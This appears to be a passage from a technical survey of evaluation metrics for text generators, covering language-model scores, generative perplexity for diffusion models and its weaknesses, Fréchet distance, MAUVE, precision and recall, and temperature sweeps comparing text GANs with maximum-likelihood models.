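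The reverse score takes a lot of computation, because every generator needs its own new language model. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* therefore used an embedding distance instead for tuning, which took up to 100 trials per type of GAN. The reverse score also depends on the new model's architecture and the number of samples it is trained on, so only scores from identical setups are comparable. As a reference point, Caccia and colleagues used the perplexity of a model that uses only word frequencies. If a reverse score is no better than that, the new model has learned little from the samples beyond word frequencies. Neither the forward nor the reverse score detects memorisation, since a generator that copied random sentences from its training data would do very well on both.

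De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspect that the scores also favour generators trained by maximum likelihood, because the evaluating models are trained the same way. In their experiments on Wikipedia text, ScratchGAN beat the maximum-likelihood model on Fréchet embedding distance, but the language-model scores suggested that the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse. Bias in the scores could explain this disagreement, but so could a real loss of diversity in ScratchGAN's samples that the embedding distance did not detect.

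### Estimating a text GAN's next-word probabilities

Held-out likelihood avoids the need for an evaluating model, but not every text GAN has explicit probabilities. To learn how likely a GAN that outputs only characters is to write "e" next, one has to run it many times. Tevet and colleagues turned this into a procedure, which they apply at each position in a test text:

1. Give the generator the true preceding characters.
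2. Have it produce the next character $N$ times, with new randomness each time.
3. Take the share of runs that produced each character as that character's probability.
4. Use the probability of the true next character to compute bits per character, as for any language model.

They also derived how many runs guarantee a good estimate. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ symbols, every probability is within $\gamma$ of its true value, except with probability $\epsilon$, if

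$$N > \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2|V|}{\epsilon}.$$

With 27 characters, $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this means 4.3 million runs for each character of the test text, but they used 2,000. They argued that few characters are plausible at any one position, and that beyond 1,600 runs, ten more changed the estimates by less than 0.001. The second argument is weak because ten runs can hardly change an average over 1,600. For a character with a true probability of 10%, the typical error after 2,000 runs is still about 0.007.

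SeqGAN provides a better check, since its exact probabilities are available. The table gives bits per character on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Exact | Estimated from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model at the time | 1.19 | |
| SeqGAN after pretraining | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| Recurrent GAN without pretraining | | 3.31 |
| Uniform guessing | 4.75 | |

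Both estimates are about 0.1 too high. Some upward error is expected, because underestimating a probability raises the negative logarithm by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The error is almost as large as the damage from adversarial training, but it is similar in both rows and does not change their order. It is far too small to explain the recurrent GAN's result.

The procedure supplies the true preceding text at every position, so exposure bias, the problem that text GANs were meant to solve, cannot affect the result. Tevet and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it puts GANs and language models on an equal footing. However, a GAN that recovered unusually well from its own mistakes would not score any better for doing so.

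### ScratchGAN's perplexity

ScratchGAN's generator is autoregressive, so de Masson d'Autume and colleagues could compute its perplexity exactly. Its perplexity on news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for the maximum-likelihood model, so ScratchGAN typically gives the true next word a probability 3.7 times lower.

*Training Language GANs from Scratch* argues that the comparison favours the maximum-likelihood model, which was trained to minimise the quantity being compared and therefore spreads its probability widely. ScratchGAN instead loses reward when its samples look unlike real text, which favours quality over diversity. In support, the paper cites Theis and colleagues, who showed that a model's likelihood does not necessarily reflect the quality of its samples.

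A generator can have low perplexity even when almost all its samples are worthless. Suppose it writes nonsense 99% of the time and otherwise samples from the maximum-likelihood model. It then gives every real sentence at least a hundredth of the probability that the maximum-likelihood model does. In a 20-word sentence, a factor of 100 is a factor of 1.26 per word, so the perplexity rises from 42 to at most 53, about a third of ScratchGAN's.

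A perplexity of 154 therefore shows that ScratchGAN gives a low probability to much of what people write, not that it writes worse sentences. This is still a flaw in a model of real text, even one trained for a different objective. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues say that closing the gap would require more diverse samples as well as better grammar and local consistency.

### Generative perplexity

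Researchers have returned to the language-model score to evaluate diffusion language models, and now call it generative perplexity. These models start from a text in which every token is masked or replaced by noise, and fill in or refine many positions at once over a series of steps. They can produce the same text in an enormous number of ways, so computing its exact probability is infeasible. Researchers therefore generate samples and compute their perplexity under a separate model, usually GPT-2 Large.

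Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, trained a student model, DiDi-Instruct, to reproduce the output of a teacher diffusion model in far fewer steps. They trained a discriminator to tell the student's partly masked texts from the teacher's, and used its log-odds as the reward for a policy gradient. They monitored the discriminator's accuracy to check that it did not saturate, but judged the text mainly by generative perplexity. The student's perplexity was 62.2 with 8 steps and 18.4 with 128, compared with 38.5 for the teacher with 1,024.

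With 1,024 steps, the student reached a generative perplexity of 15.6. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports about 17.1 for real web text from the same corpus. A generator whose text is more predictable than people's does not necessarily write better than they do.

For texts of $L$ tokens and an outside model $r$, the logarithm of generative perplexity is

$$\log \mathrm{GenPPL} = \frac{1}{L}\big[H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)\big],$$

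which is the formula behind SeqGAN's synthetic test, divided by length. Franca and Tong prove that the lowest possible value belongs to a generator that always outputs the outside model's most probable text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out how sensitive the measure is to smaller losses of diversity. If the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence per token stays the same, generative perplexity drops by 26%.

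Generative perplexity can fall by accident, even when the model is unchanged. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compares samples drawn from the same diffusion model, MDLM, using 64-bit and 32-bit random numbers. The 32-bit numbers are coarser, so rare tokens come up too seldom. With 1,024 steps, this alone cut generative perplexity from 107 to 43. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) rejects the metric because lower-temperature sampling, intentional or not, can artificially improve the score.

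Repetition within a text also lowers the score, because a passage is easier to predict once it has appeared. Amin and colleagues found that DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. They compared it with MDLM, the same type of model as its teacher, at four step counts and two sampler settings. DiDi-Instruct had better (lower) generative perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. A model judge nevertheless rated MDLM's texts higher in seven of them and equal in the eighth, though each comparison used only 40 texts per model, so the size of any one difference is uncertain.

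### Entropy and other safeguards

Most papers now report unigram entropy beside generative perplexity. If $\hat p(w)$ is the share of a text's tokens that are $w$, the entropy of that text is

$$H_{\text{uni}} = -\sum_w \hat p(w)\log \hat p(w),$$

usually averaged over all samples. It is low when a text keeps using the same few words. In the OpenWebText corpus, on which most of these models train, Pynadath and colleagues measured an average of 5.43 nats. *RangeSWA* (2026) marks some results below 5 as low in diversity and does not count them as best scores.

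DiDi-Instruct passed this check, with an entropy of 5.15 to 5.21 compared with its teacher's 5.22, but repeating a passage with a varied vocabulary barely lowers entropy. Zheng and colleagues also reported less overlap between samples than in two other distilled models, but the later comparison was with an undistilled one. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), one model's noise-like text also passed, with an entropy of 5.51, close to that of real text. Only its generative perplexity of 494 distinguished it.

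Franca and Tong built generators that do well on both measures without any training. Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over, and produces the same text every time. Mirror-5000 draws half a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens and then copies it to make the second half. They compared these with real text and with diffusion models:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU |
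|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |

Periodic-400 has a lower perplexity and a higher entropy than Plaid, one of the best diffusion models in the study, so Pynadath and colleagues' analysis would rate it as closer to real text than Plaid. They assume that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as the true entropy of their output. Periodic-400 violates this assumption because its true entropy is 0. The assumption may be safer for its intended use, which is comparing settings of ordinary trained models. But CoBit-M is a trained model, and its figures also look good even though comparing its samples with each other reveals a problem.

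Averaging can also hide faults. *Open CDLM* (2026) assembled a set of 512 texts, of which 205 were repetitive and the rest were stitched together at random. The repetitive texts had unusually low entropy and the stitched ones unusually high entropy, so average entropy changed by only 0.11%, while generative perplexity improved by 25%.

Adding another score that rates texts one at a time does not solve the problem. Amin and colleagues prove that a generator with at most two different outputs can match the best possible trade-off between any two such scores. A generator's score is the average of its texts' scores, weighted by how often it produces each one, so repeating a good text does not lower the score, even with a better outside model.

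Amin and colleagues instead use a language model to judge eight texts from one generator at a time. The judge rates each text and groups the usable ones by content. The diversity score, from 0 to 10, depends on the number of groups and how evenly the texts are spread among them. A generator that produces only two distinct texts can score at most 3.3. DiDi-Instruct scored lower than MDLM on diversity in all eight comparisons. The judge's ratings also contradicted unigram entropy in the other direction. When the team made MDLM's sampling slightly more predictable, the entropy of its texts fell by 0.44 to 0.62 nats, but they scored higher on both quality and diversity.

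Position-wise entropy, which Franca and Tong recommend, takes less computation. It measures how much the token at each position varies from sample to sample, so it is 0 for Periodic-400. It does not detect Mirror-5000, because every sample starts from new random tokens. Counting four-token sequences that recur within a text would detect Mirror-5000, since about half of its sequences are copies. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports 7.3% repetition by this count in LangFlow, a diffusion model with a good generative perplexity, compared with 0.03% to 1.15% in three others. A generator that printed the same well-written article every time would have a low repetition count but a position-wise entropy of 0.

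## Comparing distributions of text embeddings

Comparing a set of generated samples with a set of real texts can reveal repetition that scores for single texts miss. This requires a way to tell when differently worded texts are similar. Embedding models provide one by turning texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, usually of several hundred numbers each. Each set of texts becomes a cloud of points, and a generator scores well if its cloud has the same position and shape as the cloud for real text.

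### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance reduces each cloud to a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a covariance fully describe. The calculation has three steps:

1. Embed a sample of real sentences and a sample of generated ones.
2. For each set, compute the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
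3. Compute

$$F = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the squared version of a Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, with distances measured between embeddings instead of in word edits.

If the embedding is a single number, the formula becomes $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose this number falls when a sentence is garbled and otherwise varies with its subject:

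| Source | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance from real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Generator that garbles its sentences | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Generator that covers too few subjects | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Generator with both faults | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The distance responds to both quality and diversity, but it is the same for the second and third rows, so it does not identify the fault. Looking at its two terms separately would not reliably identify it either, because a generator that leaves out a subject can also shift the mean.

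*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* adapted the method from images to text using InferSent, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions, and called the result the Fréchet InferSent distance. For ScratchGAN, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder instead and chose the more general name Fréchet embedding distance. Montahaei and colleagues proposed a Fréchet BERT distance, which uses BERT features and takes the square root of the formula. Values from these three versions are not comparable because different embedding models produce numbers on different scales.

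### Evidence for the Fréchet distance

When Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly removed whole topics from a set of real sentences, the Fréchet distance rose sharply, although BLEU and Self-BLEU had not detected the loss. Two other embedding models gave similar results. The distance also rose when the researchers deleted many words. In a test with language models of three sizes, the distance generally ranked the models, and successive checkpoints of each, in the same order as perplexity did.

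The GAN with a convolutional discriminator and an LSTM generator had a BLEU score almost as good as the ordinary language model's, but its Fréchet distance was much worse, at 1.464 compared with 0.273. Across all nine generators in that comparison, the rank correlation between a low distance and a high human rating is 0.80. It falls to 0.61 without the two worst generators, which almost any measure would place last. Some disagreement is expected, because people rated single sentences, while the distance also depends on diversity.

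Semeniuta and colleagues got discouraging results for adversarial training when they used the distance between embedding distributions to choose hyperparameters. The best results came from the lowest learning rate for the pretrained generator, which amounts to hardly training it adversarially.

Montahaei and colleagues found that their version and MS-Jaccard both almost always agreed with their comparison over many temperatures, but they did not collect human ratings to test either measure.

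### Weaknesses of the Fréchet distance

Swapping words within sentences affected the Fréchet InferSent distance less than it affected BLEU. Semeniuta and colleagues suspect the cause is max pooling, InferSent's last step, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across all positions in the sentence and so discards much of the information about where each word stood. A better embedding model might solve the problem, but with InferSent, a low distance is weak evidence of correct word order.

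The Gaussian assumption can hide larger differences. In the one-number example, suppose half of the real sentences have the value 8 and the other half have 12, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. A generator could produce 10 half of the time, and 7.17 and 12.83 a quarter of the time each. Its sentences would have the same mean and standard deviation, so the Fréchet distance would be 0, although none of them would have the same embedding as a real sentence.

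Small samples make the distance too large. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and both sets of texts come from the same source. Chance differences between the two means add 0.10 to the distance on average with 10,000 texts per set, and 1.02 with 1,000. Errors in the estimated covariances add more. A comparison therefore needs equal sample sizes and the distance for real text as a reference. In Montahaei and colleagues' test on image captions, real training captions had a distance of 0.460 from the test captions, compared with 1.971 for the maximum-likelihood model and 3.574 for RankGAN.

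Sentence length can also affect the distance. For each sentence length, De Masson d'Autume and colleagues compared 10,000 real training sentences of that length with 10,000 real validation sentences of all lengths. The distance was greater for sentences much shorter or longer than average. They describe the effect as small, and part of it may reflect differences in content, since short news sentences probably cover somewhat different things from long ones. But if two generators write sentences of different lengths, the distance does not separate the effect of length from that of other differences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues therefore made sure that all the models they compared matched the lengths of real sentences.

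For longer texts, the Fréchet distance can improve when it would be expected to worsen. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 on continuing web texts for up to 1,024 tokens. Such models tend to drift off topic in long continuations, yet the Fréchet distance improved as the continuations got longer.

Cai and colleagues object that the distance barely separates similar generators. Their ten maximum-likelihood models scored between 0.010 and 0.016, and several had the same score after rounding, although the overall ranking was good. When they varied the softmax temperature from 0.8 to 1.2, the ranking no longer matched the order they had established as correct, but they had established it only for a temperature of 1.0, and another order may be correct at other temperatures.

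### MAUVE

MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues proposed, replaces the two Gaussians with histograms. Their default procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones, and embed each with GPT-2 Large. The embedding is the network's internal state at the last token.
2. Pool all the embeddings and sort them into 500 clusters of nearby points with the k-means algorithm.
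3. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, $p$ and $q$.
4. Mix the histograms in varying proportions, $r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and compute how far each one is from the mixture.
5. For each $\lambda$, plot the point

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r_\lambda)}\big), \qquad c = 5,$$

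and take the area under the resulting curve. This area is the MAUVE score. It is 1 if the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they separate.

Like the two directions of the KL divergence discussed earlier, the first divergence mainly penalises poor quality, and the second mainly penalises a loss of diversity. Comparing each histogram with a mixture keeps both divergences finite, even when some clusters contain only human or only generated texts. At $\lambda = 1/2$, their average is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

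Suppose each sentence has its own cluster. The curve for the earlier generator A, which writes only two of four equally common sentences, passes through (0.24, 0.49) at $\lambda = 1/2$, and the area is 0.28. For generator B, which writes nonsense half the time, the point is (0.49, 0.24) and the area is again 0.28. The curves are mirror images, so a reader can tell the two faults apart from the curves but not from the score.

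To test MAUVE against human judgement, Pillutla and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2, each with untruncated and with nucleus sampling. For each pair of these eight settings, people read two continuations of the same text and said which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The table gives the rank correlation of three metrics with the resulting rankings:

| Judgement | MAUVE | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU |
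|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.595 |
| Interesting | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.405 |
| Sensible | 0.857 | 0.738 | 0.524 |

A correlation of 0.952 corresponds to two swapped pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The agreement is impressive, but with only eight settings, a few changes in the human ranking could alter the figures considerably. The readers also judged single continuations, so their ratings do not test whether MAUVE measures diversity correctly.

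MAUVE handled some extreme cases well. GPT-2 XL scored 0.94 with nucleus sampling and 0.88 with untruncated sampling, but only 0.02 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and produces highly repetitive text. Pillutla and colleagues also built a sampler that began with random tokens and chose the rest to bring the text's perplexity close to that of human writing. Its text scored 0.06. MAUVE scores also worsened as continuations got longer, while the Fréchet distance did not.

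Separately trained classifiers also had more difficulty recognising text from generators with higher MAUVE scores, with rank correlations of 0.956 on news and 0.893 on stories. MAUVE could therefore replace new classifiers and use less computation, since it requires no training for each new generator. MAUVE could agree with both readers and classifiers, even though the two ranked the product-review generators in nearly opposite orders, because the readers here judged web text while the classifiers worked on news and stories. The human study also left out the repetitive setting, the kind most likely to make readers and classifiers disagree.

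### What the clusters capture

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". Its theory concerns the distributions of texts, but the calculation uses only clusters. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,q_{\text{text}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{cluster}}\,\|\,q_{\text{cluster}}) + \text{the average divergence within clusters}.$$

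MAUVE ignores the last term, which cannot be negative, so the clusters can only understate the divergence. The omission matters in practice. Pimentel and colleagues compared the probability GPT-2 gave each of its texts with the share of texts in the same cluster, and found a negative correlation. Even a simple 5-gram model estimated the probabilities far better than the clusters did.

Divergences nevertheless agreed better with human ratings when computed from clusters. Pimentel and colleagues used the same ratings to test five divergences, computing each from clusters and from 5-gram models, and all five did better with clusters. Two older ones, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve, though eight settings are too few to establish so small a difference. Most of MAUVE's success therefore comes from the clusters rather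 than from the area under the curve.

To test what the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human web texts with 2,500 others that they had altered. Shuffling all the words in a text, or removing common function words, greatly increased the divergence. Swapping the first halves of different texts also increased it, so the clusters capture some coherence. But removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the texts without articles still scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect than removing the articles. They suggest that ignoring such surface errors may be an advantage when comparing strong generators, which rarely make them. It would be a serious flaw when evaluating early text GANs, which often made such errors.

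He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found a more surprising gap by planting errors in Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. In each paragraph they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones, or shuffled ten consecutive tokens, and then computed MAUVE with two embedding models:

| Damage to each paragraph | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
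|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 |

With the default GPT-2 embeddings, nonsense at the start of every paragraph hardly changes the score, but the same nonsense at the end reduces it almost to 0. The embedding comes from the last token, and He and colleagues found that GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens. RoBERTa, which reads the text in both directions, responds to errors anywhere. With either model, the score isn't proportional to the damage, since ten bad tokens out of 256 can reduce it almost to 0.

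When He and colleagues rearranged the sentences within a paragraph but left the last one in place, the ELECTRA version of the score fell reliably as the disorder increased, but the GPT-2 and RoBERTa versions did not. ELECTRA was trained to detect which words another network had replaced, much as a discriminator does, and He and colleagues think this made it sensitive to errors. The ELECTRA version also agreed best with human ratings in their tests, but it penalised missing articles and prepositions very heavily.

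### How much the settings matter

Pillutla and colleagues had reported that MAUVE was robust to the choice of embedding. In their first study, GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings ranked the combinations of model and decoding method almost identically, with a correlation of 0.993. This is compatible with the results of the planted-error tests. An ordinary generator probably makes errors throughout its text, so an embedding that mainly reflects the ending can still rank such generators correctly. It would fail for a generator whose errors were concentrated at the beginning.

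*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a longer study by the same group, supports parts of the criticism. Many different divergences produced the same ranking, as Pimentel and colleagues would expect, and the embedding was crucial. Simple word vectors and most language-model embeddings worked, but methods without learned embeddings failed to reproduce known differences between generators.

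As an alternative to clustering, the study also trained a classifier on the embeddings and used its outputs to estimate the ratio of real to generated probability, the same ratio that determines an ideal discriminator's output. This method agreed with human ratings but was slightly worse than clustering at identifying good hyperparameters. Fitting Gaussians worked only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to very few dimensions, which is a further reason for caution about the Fréchet distance. They recommend clustering as the default.

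The number of clusters $k$ involves a compromise. With $n$ texts from each source, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Pillutla and colleagues bound the expected error of a closely related score by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{k}.$$

The last term shrinks with more clusters because each cluster combines fewer different texts. The other two grow because each cluster contains fewer texts to count. In experiments, values of $k$ from 100 to 5,000 gave almost the same ranking, but the scores could change. The scaling constant $c$ has a similar effect. Generator A's score of 0.28 with $c = 5$ would be 0.89 with $c = 1$, so a MAUVE score is hard to interpret without its settings.

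These measures are still used to evaluate synthetic data, particularly text that stands in for private records such as medical notes. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating such text, includes both MAUVE and a Fréchet distance. It acknowledges that both miss some differences but describes MAUVE's relative comparisons as robust to the choice of embedding. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with privacy guarantees, advises using equal sample sizes.

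*ACTG-ARL* (2025) is more critical of how researchers have used MAUVE for this purpose. Five embedding models commonly used for it cut off text after 75 to 256 tokens by default, so errors later in a document cannot affect the score. The paper also computed MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several embedding models, and the weaker ones gave higher scores. Like a weak classifier, a weak embedding model can miss differences between real and generated text. A high score may therefore reflect the embedding model more than the generator, even if the ranking of generators stays the same across embedding models.

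### Precision and recall

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, report the two kinds of fault separately. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall within the range of real text. Recall is the share of real texts that fall within the generator's range. For generators A and B, the exact values are:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
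|---|---|---|
| Fault | Misses half of the real sentences | Half of the output is nonsense |
| MAUVE | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |

Le Bronnec and colleagues give a similar example with real news articles. The reference set contained articles about world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, and the other also included business and technology articles. MAUVE was almost identical for the two test sets, but precision and recall distinguished them.

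In practice nobody knows the full range of either source, so a program estimates it from samples:

1. Embed 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts with GPT-2 Large, then compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions while keeping 90% of their variance.
2. Around each real text, draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour among the real texts. The balls together represent the range of real text.
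3. Precision is the share of generated texts that lie inside at least one of these balls.
4. For recall, draw balls around the generated texts in the same way and count the real texts inside them.

Both values levelled off at about 3,000 samples. Using more distant neighbours makes the balls larger and pushes both values towards 1, so results are comparable only when they use the same settings.

Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the method to open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning tended to raise precision (quality) and lower recall (diversity), a trade-off that MAUVE alone could not have shown.

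High precision does not guarantee good writing. The method uses GPT-2 embeddings, as MAUVE does by default, so it may also be insensitive to errors early in a text, although Le Bronnec and colleagues report consistent results with other embedding models. Outliers can also inflate precision, because an unusual real text has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, and bad generated texts inside that ball count as precise.

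Recall can also miss partial mode collapse, because it depends on whether the generator covers a region, not on how often it samples from that region. Suppose half of the real articles are about sport, but only 1% of a generator's are. A set of 4,000 samples would still contain 40 sports articles. If these are spread out, the balls around them will be large and may contain most of the real sports articles, so recall could stay close to 1. MAUVE compares how often each cluster occurs, so its score would fall sharply.

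## Measuring quality and diversity together

Separate scores for quality and diversity can show which fault a generator has, but often not which of two generators is better. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, the SeqGAN with one reward per sentence scored slightly better than the ordinary language model on the language-model score, which reflects quality, but clearly worse on the reverse score, which also reflects diversity. Neither model can be called better overall without a rule for how much diversity a gain in quality is worth.

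Two scores are more misleading if they come from different decoding settings. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) report in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that researchers commonly computed a model's perplexity from its full distribution but showed human raters only the output of beam search. A model can then score well on both diversity and quality even if no single setting produces text that is both varied and good.

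### The temperature sweep

Caccia and colleagues proposed comparing whole curves instead of single points. An autoregressive generator computes a raw score $o_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The softmax temperature $\alpha$ divides the scores first:

$$p_\alpha(w) = \frac{\exp(o_w/\alpha)}{\sum_v \exp(o_v/\alpha)}.$$

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near 0, the generator always picks the most probable word. A maximum-likelihood model of news wrote ungrammatical sentences at a temperature of 2 and mostly grammatical but often incoherent ones at 1. At 0.7, its sentences were good and still varied. At 0, it wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every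 time.

The temperature sweep has four steps:

1. Sample from each generator at a series of temperatures.
2. Score each set of samples for quality and for diversity.
3. Plot quality against diversity, with one curve per generator.
4. Compare the curves. A generator whose quality is better at every level of diversity is the better one by these two metrics. If the curves cross, each generator is preferable in part of the range.

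For the SeqGAN above, this would mean lowering the ordinary language model's temperature until its language-model score matched the SeqGAN's. If the ordinary model's reverse score were still better, the SeqGAN would offer no advantage over lowering the temperature.

Sweeping the temperature is also fairer than sampling every model at a temperature of 1, because training can make one model's output more predictable than another's at the same setting. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in the temperature used during training. The generators adapted to that temperature, so those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied samples at test time, the opposite of what an earlier paper had suggested.

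Caccia and colleagues suggest the area under the curve for anyone who needs a single number. But the area depends on the range of temperatures used and doesn't show whether the models' curves cross.

### Text GANs against a maximum-likelihood model

Caccia and colleagues tested their improved version of SeqGAN, which they had tuned with 300 trials per dataset. The maximum-likelihood model used the same code without adversarial training and got only a sixth as many trials, so the tuning favoured the GAN.

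The first test was SeqGAN's synthetic one, in which a random network scores the samples. These are the quality scores, with the GAN figures taken from the original papers:

| Generator | Quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL, a GAN based on inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
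| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

On this score, an ordinary maximum-likelihood model sampled at a lower temperature beat all the new GANs. It also kept its lead along the whole curve when held-out likelihood was the second axis. Cooperative training, which avoids reinforcement learning, matched it on this test but fell behind on real text.

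Caccia and colleagues compared models on news sentences from the EMNLP2017 collection using two pairs of metrics: BLEU with Self-BLEU, and the language-model score with the reverse score. The maximum-likelihood model won at every level of diversity on both pairs. For SeqGAN, LeakGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN, the BLEU comparison uses only one published result for each. The maximum-likelihood model beats those results, but the comparison doesn't show how the four GANs would perform at other temperatures.

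Montahaei and colleagues trained SeqGAN, RankGAN, MaliGAN and a maximum-likelihood model on one platform and sampled each at temperatures from about 0.3 to 5. On news, the maximum-likelihood model ranked first, followed by MaliGAN, RankGAN and SeqGAN. In their version of the synthetic test, SeqGAN had the best quality score at a temperature of 1, but the maximum-likelihood model was closest to the true distribution, with a Bhattacharyya distance of 7.1 compared with 10.1 for SeqGAN. This distance penalises both poor quality and missing variety.

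Caccia and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives the generator its good trade-off between quality and diversity. Adversarial training then lowers the entropy of the generator's output, which can make the samples look better and lead researchers to credit the GAN.

### Several runs instead of the best one

Luck can also determine which model scores best. Earlier text-GAN papers reported only their best result. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* criticises this practice because GANs are very sensitive to their settings and random seeds. Its protocol tries up to 100 random combinations of settings for each type of model, keeps the one with the lowest Fréchet distance, then retrains that model seven times with different seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. In the search, GAN results varied considerably more than the language model's, and the best result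 usually came from a lucky seed.

In the human ratings, the SeqGAN with one reward per sentence led the language model by 0.12 points on average, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the language model. If single-run results follow a bell curve, the best of seven runs is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so comparing only the best runs would widen the lead to about 0.31.

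With this protocol, none of the eight GANs was convincingly better than the language model. The language model was not convincingly better than that SeqGAN either, because the metrics gave conflicting results. The protocol gives a margin of error for each score, but it cannot resolve such conflicts because it does not vary the temperature.

### ScratchGAN and the choice of metrics

The GANs in these comparisons that came close to the baseline had all started from maximum-likelihood training. ScratchGAN had not, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues measured it at several temperatures. Its result depended on the metric:

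| Metric | ScratchGAN compared with the maximum-likelihood model |
|---|---|
| BLEU and Self-BLEU, on news | Behind, but much closer than earlier GANs |
| Fréchet embedding distance, on news and Wikipedia text | Slightly ahead |
| Language-model and reverse scores, on news and Wikipedia text | Behind on diversity |

These results may be compatible, because ScratchGAN's sentences often have a plausible topic but faulty grammar, which a language model penalises more than the Fréchet distance does. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conclude that ScratchGAN trades some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

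How they selected the models may also have helped ScratchGAN. They chose its settings and final checkpoint by Fréchet distance, the metric on which it won, but chose the maximum-likelihood model by perplexity. Their main comparison with an earlier GAN gives ScratchGAN a distance of 0.015 on news, but its average over 50 seeds was 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.0008.

Copying from the training text does not explain ScratchGAN's result. Its samples were less likely to share a sequence of five or more words with that text than the maximum-likelihood model's samples, or even real validation sentences, were.

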